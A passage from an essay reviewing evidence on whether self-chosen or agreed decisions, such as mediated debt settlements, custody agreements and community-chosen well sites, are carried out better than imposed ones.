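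The ENGAGE trial, which Patel and colleagues published in 2021, tested choice separately from the other parts of its program. It enrolled adults from lower-income neighborhoods in and around Philadelphia who had heart disease or a raised risk of it. Everyone wore a step counter, and the researchers measured how much each person normally walked. They then randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of four versions of a game with points and levels. The versions differed only in the daily step goal. People chose their own goal in two versions, and the researchers set it in the other two. Within each pair, one version introduced the full goal immediately and the other built up to it gradually.

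Only the people who chose their own goal and started on it at once clearly took more daily steps than the control group, and they kept up the extra walking after the game ended. People who chose a goal and built up to it did not walk reliably more than the control group, and neither did people with an assigned goal, whether they started at once or gradually.

This is probably the most direct evidence that self-chosen goals can produce lasting follow-through in ordinary life, but it has two weaknesses. First, the people who chose a goal and approached it gradually did not do well, although they should have if choosing were enough by itself. A slow start may weaken commitment, or the successful version's result may have been partly due to luck. Second, finding that one group beat the control while another did not is weaker evidence than finding that the first group beat the second.

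The trial also didn't control for the goal itself, since people who set their own could pick one that suited their knees and working hours. A better test would let one person choose a goal, assign the same goal to someone with similar habits and health, and compare how far the two walk.

### Whether the effect is large enough to matter

The invented household budgets give a rough way to judge the size of these effects, although the share of students who cooperate in a game is not the same as the share of a budget that a couple carry out. In that example, imposing the couple's own budget gave a worse result if it lowered follow-through by more than 3.75 percentage points. The weighted estimate from the Brown experiments is 13 points. If a couple responded at all like those students, the bank would do better to ask them, even if they spent an evening arguing about it.

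The comparison is less favorable when the optimizer has a better plan, such as the budget that yielded 50 at 50 percent follow-through. Suppose the couple would also carry out 50 percent of their own budget, worth 80, if someone imposed it, and that choosing it adds 13 points:

80 × 0.63 − 3 = 47.4

The optimizer's plan is still slightly ahead. The couple would do better with their own budget only if it were worth at least a little over 84. A process effect of this size can make up for a somewhat worse plan, but not for one that is a fifth worse, unless the couple's plan also fits them better.

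The York experiment is the closer comparison for a person living alone. Its data are compatible with both a true effect of zero and the estimated 9 percent, and whether choosing is better depends on which is correct. If the effect is zero, imposing the budget the person would have written is better by 56 to 53, as before. If choosing makes people do 9 percent more, follow-through on the imposed budget drops from 70 to about 64 percent, which lowers its result to 51, slightly below the 53 for choosing.

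Any benefit from choosing rules may need to be renewed as a group changes. A couple whose teenage children start spending their own money, or a firm that replaces half its staff, will soon have members who never agreed to the rules. Langenbach and Tausch suggest voting on rules again at regular intervals. Each vote takes time and effort, however, and in their experiment people contributed less after a rule was voted down than they did without a vote.

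## Is being heard enough, or must people agree?

The students who voted on fines helped make the decision. Listening to people is easier for an optimizer than sharing the decision with them, because it can collect everyone's views and still impose the option it scores highest. If people carried out that decision as well as one they had agreed to, the optimizer would have little reason to offer anyone a veto.

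### Speaking before and after the decision

Being heard can make a procedure seem fairer even when it cannot change the decision. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley studied students working on a task for which an experimenter set a goal. Some students gave their views before the experimenter set the goal, some gave them only afterwards, and others had no chance to speak. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change the goal still rated it fairer than those who never spoke. Feeling in control explained some of the benefit of speaking, but not all of it.

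People may not even have to speak to see a procedure as fair. *Action or opportunity* reports a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates in which the opportunity to speak predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but actually speaking did not. If the same holds outside the laboratory, a bank could earn some goodwill by offering a comment form, even if few customers fill it in.

However, a student can think a goal is fair and still make little effort to reach it. Much of the evidence that fair treatment makes people comply comes from surveys about the police, in which people who think officers act fairly also report obeying the law more. Nagin and Telep argued in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017) that this correlation doesn't show that fair treatment causes compliance. People who already respect the law may think better of the police, and officers may be more polite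 to people who give them no trouble.

A randomized trial avoids that problem. In *Reforming the Police Through Procedural Justice Training* (2022), Weisburd and colleagues gave some officers in three American cities intensive training in listening to people, explaining decisions and treating everyone with respect. The trained officers worked in randomly chosen crime hot spots, and officers without the training worked in the others. Crime fell in the trained officers' hot spots relative to the others, and the trained officers made far fewer arrests. Residents of their hot spots were less likely to think the police harassed people, but they didn't rate the police as significantly more legitimate.

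The trial therefore supports fair treatment more than the usual explanation of why it works, which is that fair treatment makes an authority seem legitimate and people then obey it. The trial also can't show how much listening contributed, because the officers learned several things at once.

### Paying a debt in Maine

Small claims courts allow a closer comparison of voice with consent, because both sides tell their story whether the case goes to trial or mediation. At a trial, the judge then decides. In mediation, the mediator can suggest a settlement, but it takes effect only if both sides agree.

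McEwen and Maiman (1984), in *Mediation in Small Claims Court*, compared mediation with trial in six Maine courts that heard claims of up to $800. A mediator usually sat down with both sides for 20 to 40 minutes. About 65 percent of mediations ended in a signed agreement, which became the court's judgment once the judge approved it. The remaining cases went to trial. A few pairs of litigants settled by themselves in the courthouse, often because the judge had told them to try.

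McEwen and Maiman asked plaintiffs, and sometimes defendants, whether the defendant had paid. If the debt was still outstanding at the first interview, they asked again 6 to 18 months after the case. The table covers 316 cases in which the defendant owed something.

| How the case ended | Cases | Paid in full | Paid part | Paid nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediated agreement | 114 | 80.7% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
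| Agreement the parties negotiated alone | 29 | 48.3% | 37.9% | 13.8% |
| Judgment after mediation failed | 36 | 61.1% | 13.9% | 25.0% |
| Judgment without mediation | 137 | 44.5% | 20.4% | 35.0% |

McEwen and Maiman concluded that consent binds people more strongly than a judge's order does. But people who negotiated alone (the second row of the table) were hardly more likely to pay in full than people under a judge's order, even though they had consented just as much as people who used a mediator. If consent alone made people more likely to pay, the first two rows should look alike.

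Differences between the defendants explain only some of the gap between those two rows. Businesses, landlords and public agencies paid more reliably than individuals, and they made up 46 percent of defendants in mediated agreements but only 4 of the 29 in negotiated ones. Among individuals, 73 percent paid in full after mediation, 40 percent after negotiation and 36 percent after a judgment without mediation.

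So either the mediator added something, or easier cases went to mediation. A mediator can help people work out what they can afford, write the terms down and witness the promise. Mediated agreements were also for a smaller share of the plaintiff's claim, averaging 55 percent, compared with 77 percent for negotiated agreements and 80 percent for judgments.

Consent may still have led people to start paying, since only 14 percent of those who negotiated alone paid nothing. McEwen and Maiman's statistical model is consistent with this. After they adjusted for the size of the debt, the type of defendant, the payment terms and other differences, reaching an agreement raised the chance of paying something by about 11 percentage points. Among defendants who paid something, having an agreement didn't reliably predict who would pay in full. But 29 negotiated cases are too few for a firm conclusion,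 and some of those defendants may have had installments that weren't yet due.

### People who had no choice of procedure

Defendants who chose mediation might have been more cooperative to begin with. But some judges required mediation, and 78.0 percent of the defendants who reached an agreement that way paid in full, compared with 82.2 percent of those who reached one after choosing mediation. Courts can apparently require mediation without losing much of the benefit, as long as people can still refuse the deal.

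Selection could also occur at settlement, because people who reach an agreement may be more willing to pay. Counting everyone the court sent to mediation, including those who failed to settle, limits this problem. McEwen and Maiman's percentages imply that 42 of these 56 defendants (75 percent) paid in full, compared with 32 of the 73 (44 percent) who went straight to trial because they had no other option.

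That gap is large, and willingness to settle can't explain it. The comparison is still not an experiment. It leaves out defendants who turned out to owe nothing, and businesses made up a larger share of the defendants who tried mediation than of those who didn't. But judges seem to have sent people to mediation mainly because of time pressure and caseload, and some cases went to trial only because no mediator was free.

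### Keeping a promise one dislikes

If people comply because they think a decision is fair, those who think it unfair should often refuse to pay. This happened after judgments, when only 46 percent of defendants who thought the judge's decision unfair paid in full, compared with 63 percent of those who thought it fair. Thinking the terms unfair made less difference after an agreement. Of the about 40 defendants who considered their own settlement unfair, 75 percent still paid in full.

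People accepted terms they disliked for many reasons. One defendant had a plane to catch and feared that the judge would impose the whole bill. A plaintiff was worn down and wanted to get away from the other side. McEwen and Maiman suggest that people feel responsible for a deal they could have refused, and that breaking it would embarrass them or clash with how they see themselves.

In self-determination theory, paying to avoid embarrassment is introjection, a form of motivation that should be fragile. It may be enough to settle a debt with one check. Keeping to a household budget requires many small decisions that nobody else sees, so a grudging promise would probably help less.

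### How much the terms mattered

Some agreements left almost nothing to carry out because defendants promised to pay on the spot or the same day. This happened in 35 percent of mediated and negotiated agreements and 9 percent of judgments, and nearly all of these defendants paid as promised. Across all cases, 74 percent of defendants paid in full after an agreement and 48 percent after a judgment. Without the immediate payments, the figures are 61 and 44 percent, so they account for roughly a third of the gap.

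Agreements could also give the defendant a reason to pay. In 14 cases, 12 of them resolved by agreement, the plaintiff took on an obligation too, such as repairing a faulty swimming pool, and the defendants all paid in full. A judge could also order such terms, but may not know that the defendant cares more about the pool than about the bill. Hayek thought a central authority would miss this kind of local knowledge, but a mediator can learn it in half an hour of conversation.

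Plaintiffs had to weigh better payment against a smaller award. Suppose that everyone who paid part of a debt paid half of it. On the averages above, a $100 claim would bring in

Mediated agreement: $55 × (0.807 + 0.123 ÷ 2) = about $48

Judgment without mediation: $80 × (0.445 + 0.204 ÷ 2) = about $44

The judgment is worth $25 more on paper but yields slightly less. This rough estimate ignores plaintiffs who lost at trial. It also multiplies averages, which overstates what plaintiffs collect because people are more likely to pay small debts than large ones. Even so, the option that is better on paper can easily yield less when nobody makes the defendant pay.

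### Debts that defendants already admitted

The legal scholar Neil Vidmar studied a similar court in Ontario and proposed another explanation for the results. A defendant who admits part of the debt may be more likely both to settle and to pay, whatever the procedure. If a shop sues a customer for $750 and the customer admits owing $500, they are arguing about only $250. Nearly all the Ontario cases began with a mediation hearing. Mediation settled 74 percent of those in which the defendant admitted part of the debt, compared with 51 percent of those in which the defendant denied all of it.

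McEwen and Maiman (1986), in *The Relative Significance of Disputing Forum and Dispute Characteristics for Outcome*, responded using Vidmar's own data. The table shows the share of Ontario defendants who paid anything.

| Defendant's position before the hearing | After mediation | After a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted part of the debt | 93% of 30 | 84% of 17 |
| Denied the whole debt | 100% of 8 | 48% of 29 |

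Admitting part of a debt does seem to affect whether people pay after a judgment. But it doesn't seem to explain the whole benefit of mediation, because people who took the same position paid more often after mediation than after a judgment. The gap was widest among people who had denied owing anything, though only eight of them had settled in mediation.

Vidmar (1987) replied in *Assessing the Effects of Case Characteristics and Settlement Forum on Dispute Outcomes* that mediators might also have frightened people into paying. His team observed 204 mediation hearings and 73 trials. Mediators often hinted at what could happen to defendants who didn't pay, while no judge discussed payment. If those hints made people pay, an optimizer could get the same result by imposing a decision and sending firm reminders.

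The Ontario mediators sometimes behaved much like judges, and some people called them "Your Honor", according to McEwen and Maiman. Mediators in Maine left more of the outcome to the parties. Vidmar conceded that consent might still play a part. He thought neither his data nor McEwen and Maiman's could show whether mediation, prior admissions or pressure explained why people paid.

### A second test in Boston

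In *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court* (1995), Wissler measured what defendants had admitted and compared three groups in four courts around Boston: people who had settled in mediation, people who had tried mediation and then gone to trial, and people who had only had a trial. She interviewed them 6 to 12 weeks after their court date.

| Group | Defendants who paid in full | Defendants who paid nothing |
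|---|---|---|
| Settled in mediation | 62% | 18% |
| Trial after mediation failed | 71% | 21% |
| Trial only | 60% | 31% |

Mediation showed almost none of the advantage in full payment that McEwen and Maiman had found. Fewer people paid nothing after mediation than after a trial alone, but that difference could be due to chance. Payment was not significantly linked to whether defendants had admitted part of the debt, which counts against Vidmar's first explanation. It also did not depend on whether they had chosen the procedure or the court had required it.

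Boston and Maine differed mostly in how people responded to judges. At the first interview in Maine, 4 to 8 weeks after the case, 73 percent of defendants had paid in full after mediation, compared with 35 percent after going straight to trial. In Boston, compliance was somewhat lower than in Maine after mediation and far higher after trial.

Low participation might have inflated the Boston figure for trials. Wissler interviewed 16 percent of the people whose cases had gone straight to trial in two courts and 36 percent in the other two, compared with 60 percent of those who had settled in mediation. But people whose mediation had failed were as willing to take part as those who had settled, and they paid their court judgments even more often. The Boston courts may have had more defendants who would pay when a judge told them to.

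Wissler found that people thought mediation fairer than a trial. Even those who failed to settle rated the fairness of their mediation at 4.38 out of 5, compared with 3.43 for their later trial. Control over how they presented their case was one of the best predictors of whether they approved of the procedure, and a better one than control over the outcome. But after Wissler allowed for the number of comparisons she had made, defendants who were happier with the procedure or the result were not significantly more likely to pay. People paid more of what they owed when the debt was smaller.

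### Making people pay without their agreement

Maine also has a debt-collection procedure called disclosure, in which debtors must come to court and reveal what they own. The state briefly made disclosure automatic. McEwen and Maiman (1988), in *Coercion and Consent*, found that automatic disclosure and mediation had similar effects on compliance.

Maine dropped automatic disclosure because it gave the courts more work and higher costs, not because people paid less under it. The state kept mediation because it was cheap and left judges with fewer cases. An institution may thus favor consent because consent saves it effort, so the survival of a mediation program is weak evidence that the program serves the people who use it.

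Research on other civil disputes gives mediation modest support. Department of Justice Canada's *The Effectiveness of Using Mediation in Selected Civil Law Disputes* combined five comparisons and found that people who went through mediation were, on average, more likely to think the other side had complied. Only one comparison assigned cases at random, and its result was not statistically significant by itself.

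A court can enforce a debt because it can check whether the money has arrived and order the debtor to appear. It is much less able to enforce a decision that requires two people to cooperate for years in private.

### Custody twelve years later

Parents who separate have to cooperate in this way. Robert Emery and his colleagues in Charlottesville, Virginia, randomly assigned families to mediate or litigate their custody disputes. All had been heading for a contested hearing, and many had low incomes, according to slides from Effective Child Therapy. The 35 families assigned to mediation averaged three two-hour sessions, and the other 36 went through the usual legal process.

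Emery and colleagues (2001), in *Child Custody Mediation and Litigation*, followed up 52 parents from the mediation group and 48 from the litigation group twelve years later. The parent who didn't live with the children saw them at least once a week in 30 percent of the mediation group and 9 percent of the litigation group. Fifteen percent of these parents in the mediation group had seen their children at most once in the past year, compared with 39 percent in the litigation group. Parents who had mediated also discussed problems with each other more and shared more decisions about raising the children, without more conflict.

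Those are remarkable differences for six hours of mediation. But the study found no difference in the mental health of parents or children, despite the additional contact. Satisfaction fell in both groups over the years. Fathers who had mediated remained much more satisfied than those who had not, while mothers in the two groups differed little. Sbarra and Emery's later analysis, *Coparenting conflict, nonacceptance, and depression among divorced adults*, found that parents who had mediated were less accepting of the end of their marriage. Staying in regular contact with a former partner may make the separation harder to accept.

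Arrangements lasted longer in the litigation group. Over twelve years, parents who had mediated changed theirs an average of 1.4 times, compared with 0.3 times for parents who had litigated. *Child custody mediation and litigation* attributes most of the changes to cooperation and flexibility. Counting durability as success would have favored litigation, even though a schedule that suits a child of three is unlikely to suit the same child at fifteen, and a visiting schedule can stay in force long after the visits have stopped.

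The link between involvement and change has at least two possible explanations. Mediation may have taught parents how to renegotiate, as we would expect from Mill's argument about practice, or parents who saw their children more often may have had more reason to adjust the schedule. Either way, the parents' ability to revise the first agreement mattered more than its terms. An optimizer that picked a better schedule on the first day but left the parents unable to revise it together might have served them badly by the fifth year.

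The study can't separate the effect of consent from the effects of other parts of mediation. Its mediators worked on feelings as well as schedules, and parents in the litigation group could also reach agreements through their lawyers. In one set of figures on the slides from Effective Child Therapy, judges decided only 1.5 percent of custody cases. The trial therefore largely compared two ways of reaching an agreement, and few parents in either group may have lived under a decision imposed by a judge.

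There is also little other research to check it against. Rudd, Ogle and Holtzworth-Munroe (2018) describe the Charlottesville work as the only study to assign families at random to mediation or litigation, and they point out that mediation didn't do better on every measure. An earlier project in Denver randomly chose two thirds of its contested custody cases for mediation. *Mediating and Litigating Custody Disputes* reports that people who settled there were more likely to comply, but comparing them with everyone else brings back the selection effect that randomizing had removed. Seeking consent also had a drawback in Denver, since the cases that failed to settle in mediation took the longest to finish. *Divorce Mediation*, a review centered on the Charlottesville trials, says only that mediation can "possibly" increase compliance.

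### Algorithms that listen

An algorithm can collect comments from millions of people at almost no cost, so companies and governments may be tempted to let people comment without giving them any say in the decision. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), by Yurrita and colleagues, tested several safeguards using hypothetical loan decisions. People thought the procedure was fairer when applicants could contest the algorithm's decision. Having a human oversee the algorithm had no detectable effect on how fair they thought it was.

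An appeal lets people be heard after the decision, with some chance of changing it. The students in the 1990 experiment valued speaking even without that chance, so a lender might gain goodwill from an appeals process that almost never reversed anything. But a lender that seriously reviews appeals also learns about mistakes it would otherwise miss, such as a missed payment that was really the bank's error.

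Letting people change a result appears to make it seem fairer to them than explaining it does. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), Lee and colleagues had an algorithm divide goods among the members of a group. Explaining the algorithm's standards didn't by itself make the division seem fairer, and explaining the result made it seem fairer to some people and less fair to others. People thought the result was fairer when the group could adjust the division together. Some of that gain may have come from a better division, because members could move goods to whoever wanted them most.

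The value of a veto may also depend on the kind of decision. In Schaap and Bosse's 2025 experiments, having the final say over an algorithm mattered more in dating than in investing.

All three studies recorded what people thought of an algorithm or which one they preferred, but none measured whether people followed through on a decision. A rejected loan applicant has nothing to carry out, but someone who receives a budget or an exercise plan does. A direct test would ask one group for their views before giving them a budget, give another group the same budget but let them reject it, and compare what the two groups spent over the following year. It would have to count the people who rejected the budget too, to keep the groups comparable.

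## Do communities get better projects when they choose them?

Neighbors who share a sewer or a well have to settle on one plan. Governments and charities used to make most of these decisions for them, but many now let residents choose. Researchers have compared the two approaches using outcomes such as infant deaths, access to clean water and the condition of roads.

### How participatory budgeting works

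In participatory budgeting, residents help decide how a city spends part of its money. The best-known version began in 1989 in Porto Alegre, a Brazilian city of about 1.2 million people, after the left-wing Workers' Party won the mayor's office. *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality* (Gonçalves, 2013) describes a yearly cycle in which officials divide the city into districts and each district holds assemblies open to any resident. At the assemblies, residents hear what happened to last year's projects, discuss what the area needs, list the investments they want and elect representatives.

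Some of these representatives, called delegates, combine the lists into a ranking for the whole city. Others, called councilors, work with officials on the investment plan. They consider how popular each request is, but also how many people the project would serve, how poor the area is and whether the city can afford and build it. The plan then goes to the city's legislature. Once it passes, the delegates and councilors monitor the work and report delays to the mayor.

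Under participatory budgeting in Brazil, the mayor keeps a great deal of power. Brazilian budgets permit spending without requiring it, so a mayor can decline to fund a project that residents voted for. The mayor also decides whether the city uses participatory budgeting at all. Residents' main protection is a public record of what the mayor promised to build. The process falls somewhere between giving residents a voice and sharing the decision with them, depending on how seriously the mayor takes the vote.

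Fewer than a thousand people took part in Porto Alegre's assemblies in the first two years. Attendance rose to 8,000 in 1992, after the city had built some of the first projects, and later to more than 20,000 a year, or about 2 percent of residents. People at the assemblies were poorer than the average resident and more likely to be women, although councilors tended to be richer or better educated than average. Since so few residents took part, any benefit to the city as a whole probably came from better projects or closer monitoring. The sense of having chosen, which may explain some results of laboratory votes, could have affected only those few.

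### Health spending and infant deaths in Brazil

Gonçalves followed 3,650 areas of Brazil from 1990 to 2004, 228 of which used participatory budgeting at some point. The analysis compared changes in each area after it adopted the process with changes elsewhere over the same years, adjusting for the mayor's party and trends in each state. Areas that adopted it raised the share of their budgets spent on health and sanitation by 2 to 3 percentage points, or 20 to 30 percent of the 1990 share. They did not spend more overall, so the money came from other services. Infant mortality fell by 1 to 2 more deaths per 1,000 infants than elsewhere, or about 5 to 10 percent of the 1990 rate.

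Gonçalves concluded that spending had moved closer to what residents wanted. Votes in Porto Alegre only partly support this. Sanitation was among residents' top three priorities in nine of the thirteen years from 1992 to 2004. But housing was their first choice in five of those years, and the budget category that includes housing received a smaller share of spending in the areas that adopted the process. Other cities may have voted differently, but most published no systematic record.

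*Improving Social Well-Being Through New Democratic Institutions* (Touchton and Wampler, 2014) covers the 253 Brazilian cities with at least 100,000 residents from 1989 to 2008. It compares cities that used participatory budgeting with cities of similar size, wealth, politics and location that did not. Adoption was associated with 6 percent more spending per person on health and sanitation and 11 percent lower infant mortality. After eight or more years of participatory budgeting, spending was 23 percent higher than in cities without it.

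The cities in both studies chose to adopt participatory budgeting, and those that did were already richer and more urban. Gonçalves notes that Workers' Party mayors who didn't adopt it often had debts and wage bills that left them nothing to invest, or had to share power with other parties. Comparing each area with its own past removes permanent differences, and matching removes differences that appear in the records. Neither method can rule out that a mayor who cared about poor neighborhoods introduced participatory budgeting and improved the clinics at the same time.

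One of Touchton and Wampler's results makes this a serious possibility. Cities that had used the process for less than four years already had lower infant mortality than cities that had never used it, but they weren't spending significantly more on health and sanitation. Closer monitoring by residents could explain that, and so could a mayor who was already improving services. The larger effects after eight years are also hard to interpret, because mayors could drop the process and may have kept it mainly where things were going well. Touchton and Wampler acknowledge that an earlier study by Boulding and Wampler found no dramatic improvement in well-being between 1991 and 2000.

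In *Does Increasing Public Spending in Health Improve Health?*, Clarke, Rocha and Szklo (2024) studied a constitutional amendment that forced Brazilian municipalities to spend at least a minimum amount on health. Infant mortality fell as a result. This is similar to the benefit from participatory budgeting, some of which may therefore come from spending more on health, whoever makes that decision.

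However, residents' involvement may also have made the spending more effective. Gonçalves found that a 10-point rise in the share spent on health and sanitation was associated with about 0.4 fewer deaths per 1,000 infants in areas without participatory budgeting, and about 1.6 fewer in areas with it. Residents may have directed the money to the streets that most needed drains, or pressed the city to finish the work. Again, the mayors who consulted residents may just have been better at running a city.

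More recent research hasn't settled the matter. Touchton, McNulty and Wampler (2024), in *Participatory budgeting and well-being*, reviewed evidence from around the world and found very few rigorous large comparisons. They concluded that the benefits depend on a program's rules and local conditions. An experiment by Beuermann and Amelina also suggests that local conditions matter. It offered training and advice to municipalities already required to use participatory budgeting. According to Madajewicz, Tompsett and Habib (2017), in *Community Participation in Decision-Making*, the help improved results only where local government was administratively mature and had been decentralized for some time.

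### Three ways to choose the site of a well

Development agencies often give villages money and let them choose, and sometimes build and maintain, their own projects, an approach called community-driven development. Several experiments, including one by Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, compared villages with and without such a program. *When Does Community Participation in Decision-Making Improve Outcomes?* (Habib, Madajewicz and Tompsett, 2023) argues that these experiments can't separate the effect of participation from the effect of the project. A village with a new well will probably be better off than one without, whoever chose the site.

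The same three researchers ran an experiment in rural Bangladesh that avoids this problem. Many wells there contain arsenic, which can cause cancer and heart disease in people who drink the water for years. Deeper wells usually reach safe water, but few households can afford one. Between 2008 and 2011, a Bangladeshi charity offered more than 120 villages up to three safe water sources each. Each village had to raise 10 to 20 percent of the cost within 12 weeks and could refuse the offer by not paying. The charity's staff gave all villages the same technical help and checked that the water was safe. The researchers randomly assigned each village to one of three ways of choosing the sites.

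In the top-down process, staff usually spent two days mapping the village with residents and then chose the sites themselves. They looked for places where many households lacked safe water and, where possible, used public land such as a school or mosque so that no family could control the well. In the unregulated process, villagers decided however they liked. Residents later said that small groups of influential people, usually men, had made the decision in closed meetings.

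The regulated process also left the decision to the village but set rules for making it. Madajewicz and colleagues designed these rules to limit elite capture, in which influential people take most of the benefit of a project meant for everyone:

- Villagers had to decide at an open meeting of at least 20 people, including at least five poorer women, five poorer men, five better-off women and five better-off men.
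- Staff met each of these four groups separately beforehand and encouraged them to take an active part.
- Everyone at the meeting had to agree. If they couldn't, they met again or gave up the project.
- Staff attended the meeting to make sure that everyone could speak and that the agreement was real. They also checked that the wells went where the meeting had decided.

The table shows how much each process raised the percentage of households using safe water, in villages where ordinary wells were possible.

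| Process | Who chose the sites | Both regions | Gopalganj | Matlab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down | The charity's staff | 14 points | 21 points | 10 points |
| Unregulated | Villagers, by any method | 15 points | 19 points | 12 points |
| Regulated | Villagers, unanimously in an open meeting | 27 points | 42 points | 14 points |

According to the published study's abstract in the AEA RCT Registry, the regulated process had an advantage of about 80 percent over the top-down one. The rounded averages in the table imply slightly more. Handing over the decision without the rules produced practically no advantage.

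Villages built similar numbers of wells under all three processes, so the main difference was how many people could use them. A rich villager could offer to pay the village's whole share, put the well on family land, promise to let everyone use it and then break the promise. A single influential person paid for a well more often under the unregulated process. Villagers who hadn't contributed told the researchers they felt uncomfortable using it. In regulated villages, people argued over whose land to use and favored owners they trusted to let others in. Some villagers who would not benefit from the new wells also seem to have gained access to existing ones, probably in return for their agreement.

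The top-down staff knew about the risk of capture, so they looked for public land. Public land is scarce in Bangladeshi villages, so the wells were often farther from people's homes. Villagers could allow a well on private land because they knew which owners were likely to keep their word. Hayek thought a planner would lack this kind of local knowledge, and the staff did not gain it from two days of consultation.

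Madajewicz and colleagues found no evidence that the differences in well use arose because people accepted the process or trusted the charity. Letting villagers choose seems to have helped by producing better sites and fairer access, rather than by making people more committed to a well they had chosen. That favors the argument from local knowledge over the argument from follow-through, at least for a benefit as obvious as clean water.

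### Why the rules worked in one region

The regulated process gave every person at the meeting a veto, which may have mattered more than the chance to speak. Habib and colleagues write that many people attended but only a few, overwhelmingly high-status men, took an active part. They use a simple model to show how the quieter villagers could still affect the outcome. A powerful family proposes a site, and any other household can block it but may suffer for it later, perhaps by losing the family's favor. If the family expects someone to object to a well behind its own wall, it will propose a more accessible site from the start, so the veto changes the decision even though no one uses it.

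In the model, people risk offending a powerful neighbor only if they have enough to gain, which may explain why the rules made so much difference in Gopalganj and so little in Matlab. Gopalganj had less safe water before the project, so its residents would have lost more from a badly placed well. But villages there were also larger, poorer, more unequal and less used to working together. Among the village characteristics Habib and colleagues examined, poor access to safe water and weak community ties stood out as predictors of an advantage for the regulated process over the unregulated one. Their statistical tests were too weak to confirm either explanation.

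The experiment can't show which rules mattered, because villages received all of them together. A veto might achieve little if nobody from outside were watching, and staff might have prevented the worst abuses without a veto. In Matlab, the project director mistakenly put every village in one area into the program instead of leaving some out at random. That weakens comparisons with villages that got no wells, but the three processes can still be compared with each other because the researchers assigned them at random.

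The rules added little to the charity's costs. It spent about as much on the regulated process as on the top-down one, and at most 20 percent less on the unregulated one. The regulated process did take more of the villagers' time.

### Happier residents, similar projects

Choosing can also make people more satisfied without changing what they get. In an Indonesian experiment by Benjamin Olken, some villages chose projects by plebiscite and others in meetings of representatives. Madajewicz and colleagues report that plebiscites made villagers much more satisfied and made the choice seem more legitimate, but had little effect on which projects won. Beath, Christia and Enikolopov found the same in Afghanistan, and also found that wider participation reduced the influence of elites. But a historical study by Hinnerich and Pettersson-Lidbom found that direct democracy was more open to elite capture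 than representative democracy.

Local people had some part in the decision under every method compared, so these studies show how the method of choosing matters, not what happens when an outsider chooses. Another Indonesian experiment, by Alatas and colleagues, did include an outside optimizer. *Does Participation Improve Development Outcomes?*, a chapter in a World Bank review, describes how they compared ways of deciding which households were poor enough to receive a payment. In a third of the villages, a formula chose households using information that officials had collected about them. In another third, residents ranked the households at a meeting. In the rest, officials used the formula to check the residents' choices.

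Residents chose no better than the formula, and probably somewhat worse, when judged by how much each household spent per person. But villagers were more satisfied when residents had done the ranking, and the residents' rankings agreed more closely with how poor people considered themselves. Alatas and colleagues concluded that residents had a different idea of poverty. If so, the formula scored higher partly because the researchers had used its definition of success.

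Elites did not distort these choices, even in villages where only the elite met. That may be because the payment was small and came only once, so they had little to gain. Village leaders may also have behaved well because they knew researchers were watching.

### Keeping projects in repair

The Bangladesh researchers measured water use no more than about two years after the wells went in, which is too soon to tell how well villagers will maintain them. *Can good projects succeed in bad communities?* (Khwaja, 2009) studies maintenance directly in Baltistan, a mountainous region of northern Pakistan. It covers 132 projects, including irrigation channels, roads, flood defenses and small hydroelectric plants, in 99 randomly chosen communities. Outside organizations helped build the projects, but the villagers alone had to maintain them. Floods, landslides and extreme temperatures quickly damage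 anything people neglect, so a project's condition is a reasonable measure of how well villagers maintained it.

Engineers and survey staff scored each project on its physical condition, how much of its purpose it still served and how much of the necessary maintenance villagers did. The three scores averaged about 68 on a scale of roughly 0 to 100. Residents also reported which decisions they had taken part in. Khwaja classed some of these as non-technical, such as the type of project and the rules for using it, and others as technical, such as the project's design and scale.

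Simply comparing villages would be misleading. Khwaja found signs that more capable communities took on more difficult projects, which would hide some of the benefit of anything they did well. To deal with this, Khwaja used the 33 communities that had two suitable projects each. In simplified form, the model is:

score = community's general ability + effects of participation + effects of the project's other features

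Both projects in a village share the same general ability, so subtracting one project's score from the other's cancels it out. Suppose a village's road scores 80 and its irrigation channel scores 70, and more residents helped choose the road than the channel. The village's wealth, leaders and habits of cooperation can't explain the 10-point gap by themselves, because they are the same for both projects. Khwaja also adjusted for each project's type, age and complexity, among other things.

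A 10-percentage-point increase in participation in non-technical decisions was associated with a maintenance score about 5.5 points higher, while the same increase in technical decisions was associated with a score about 3.8 points lower. Khwaja roughly estimates that a 10-point improvement in the score is worth $26 a year to a household, so the 5.5-point gain would be worth about $14 a year.

Increasing participation in non-technical decisions from a fairly low level to a fairly high one (from the 25th to the 75th percentile) raised the predicted score by 14.7 points. The same increase for technical decisions lowered it by 18.5 points, so involving people more in both would have produced no net gain. Some other features mattered more. For example, extensions of existing projects scored 42 points higher than new projects, perhaps because villagers already had a system for looking after them.

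The estimated effects of participation are uncertain because they come from only 64 of the 132 projects, and neither is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Estimates from the full sample, which don't compare projects within the same community, point in the same direction but are about half as large. Two projects in one village can also differ in ways nobody recorded. If an agency sent a bad engineer, for example, villagers might have taken over the technical decisions because the design was already going wrong.

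Villagers might also be more likely to remember taking part in a project if it turned out well. Khwaja tested for this and found that people who rated a project's condition above their neighbors' ratings didn't report more participation. The test would miss an error that a whole village shared. But this kind of error would make participation look helpful, so it can't easily explain the harmful effect of participation in technical decisions.

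### Can aims and technical means be separated?

These results suggest a simple division of labor, in which residents decide what they want and experts work out how to provide it. Another study by Olken, on corruption in Indonesian road building, seems to support this. It found that government audits reduced corruption more than monitoring by villagers. According to Madajewicz and colleagues, villagers' monitoring reduced missing spending on labor but not on materials. It is presumably easier for villagers to tell whether workers received their wages than how much gravel lies under a road.

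The wells in Bangladesh are harder to classify. An engineer can judge whether a site has safe water underneath, but villagers know better whether the landowner will let poorer neighbors use the well. The project therefore let villagers choose the site and let staff reject it on technical grounds. Treating the whole decision as technical, as the top-down process did, would have lost the villagers' knowledge of one another.

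Even the choice of equipment depended on what residents were willing to do. In 16 villages in Gopalganj, the only feasible source of safe water was a plant that filtered out arsenic, which would work only if someone operated it. The charity could have built up to 32 of them, but villages accepted only five. Residents said that the plants took up too much space, needed too much work and didn't seem reliable. Price doesn't appear to have been the reason, since villages in Matlab readily accepted wells that cost them just as much.

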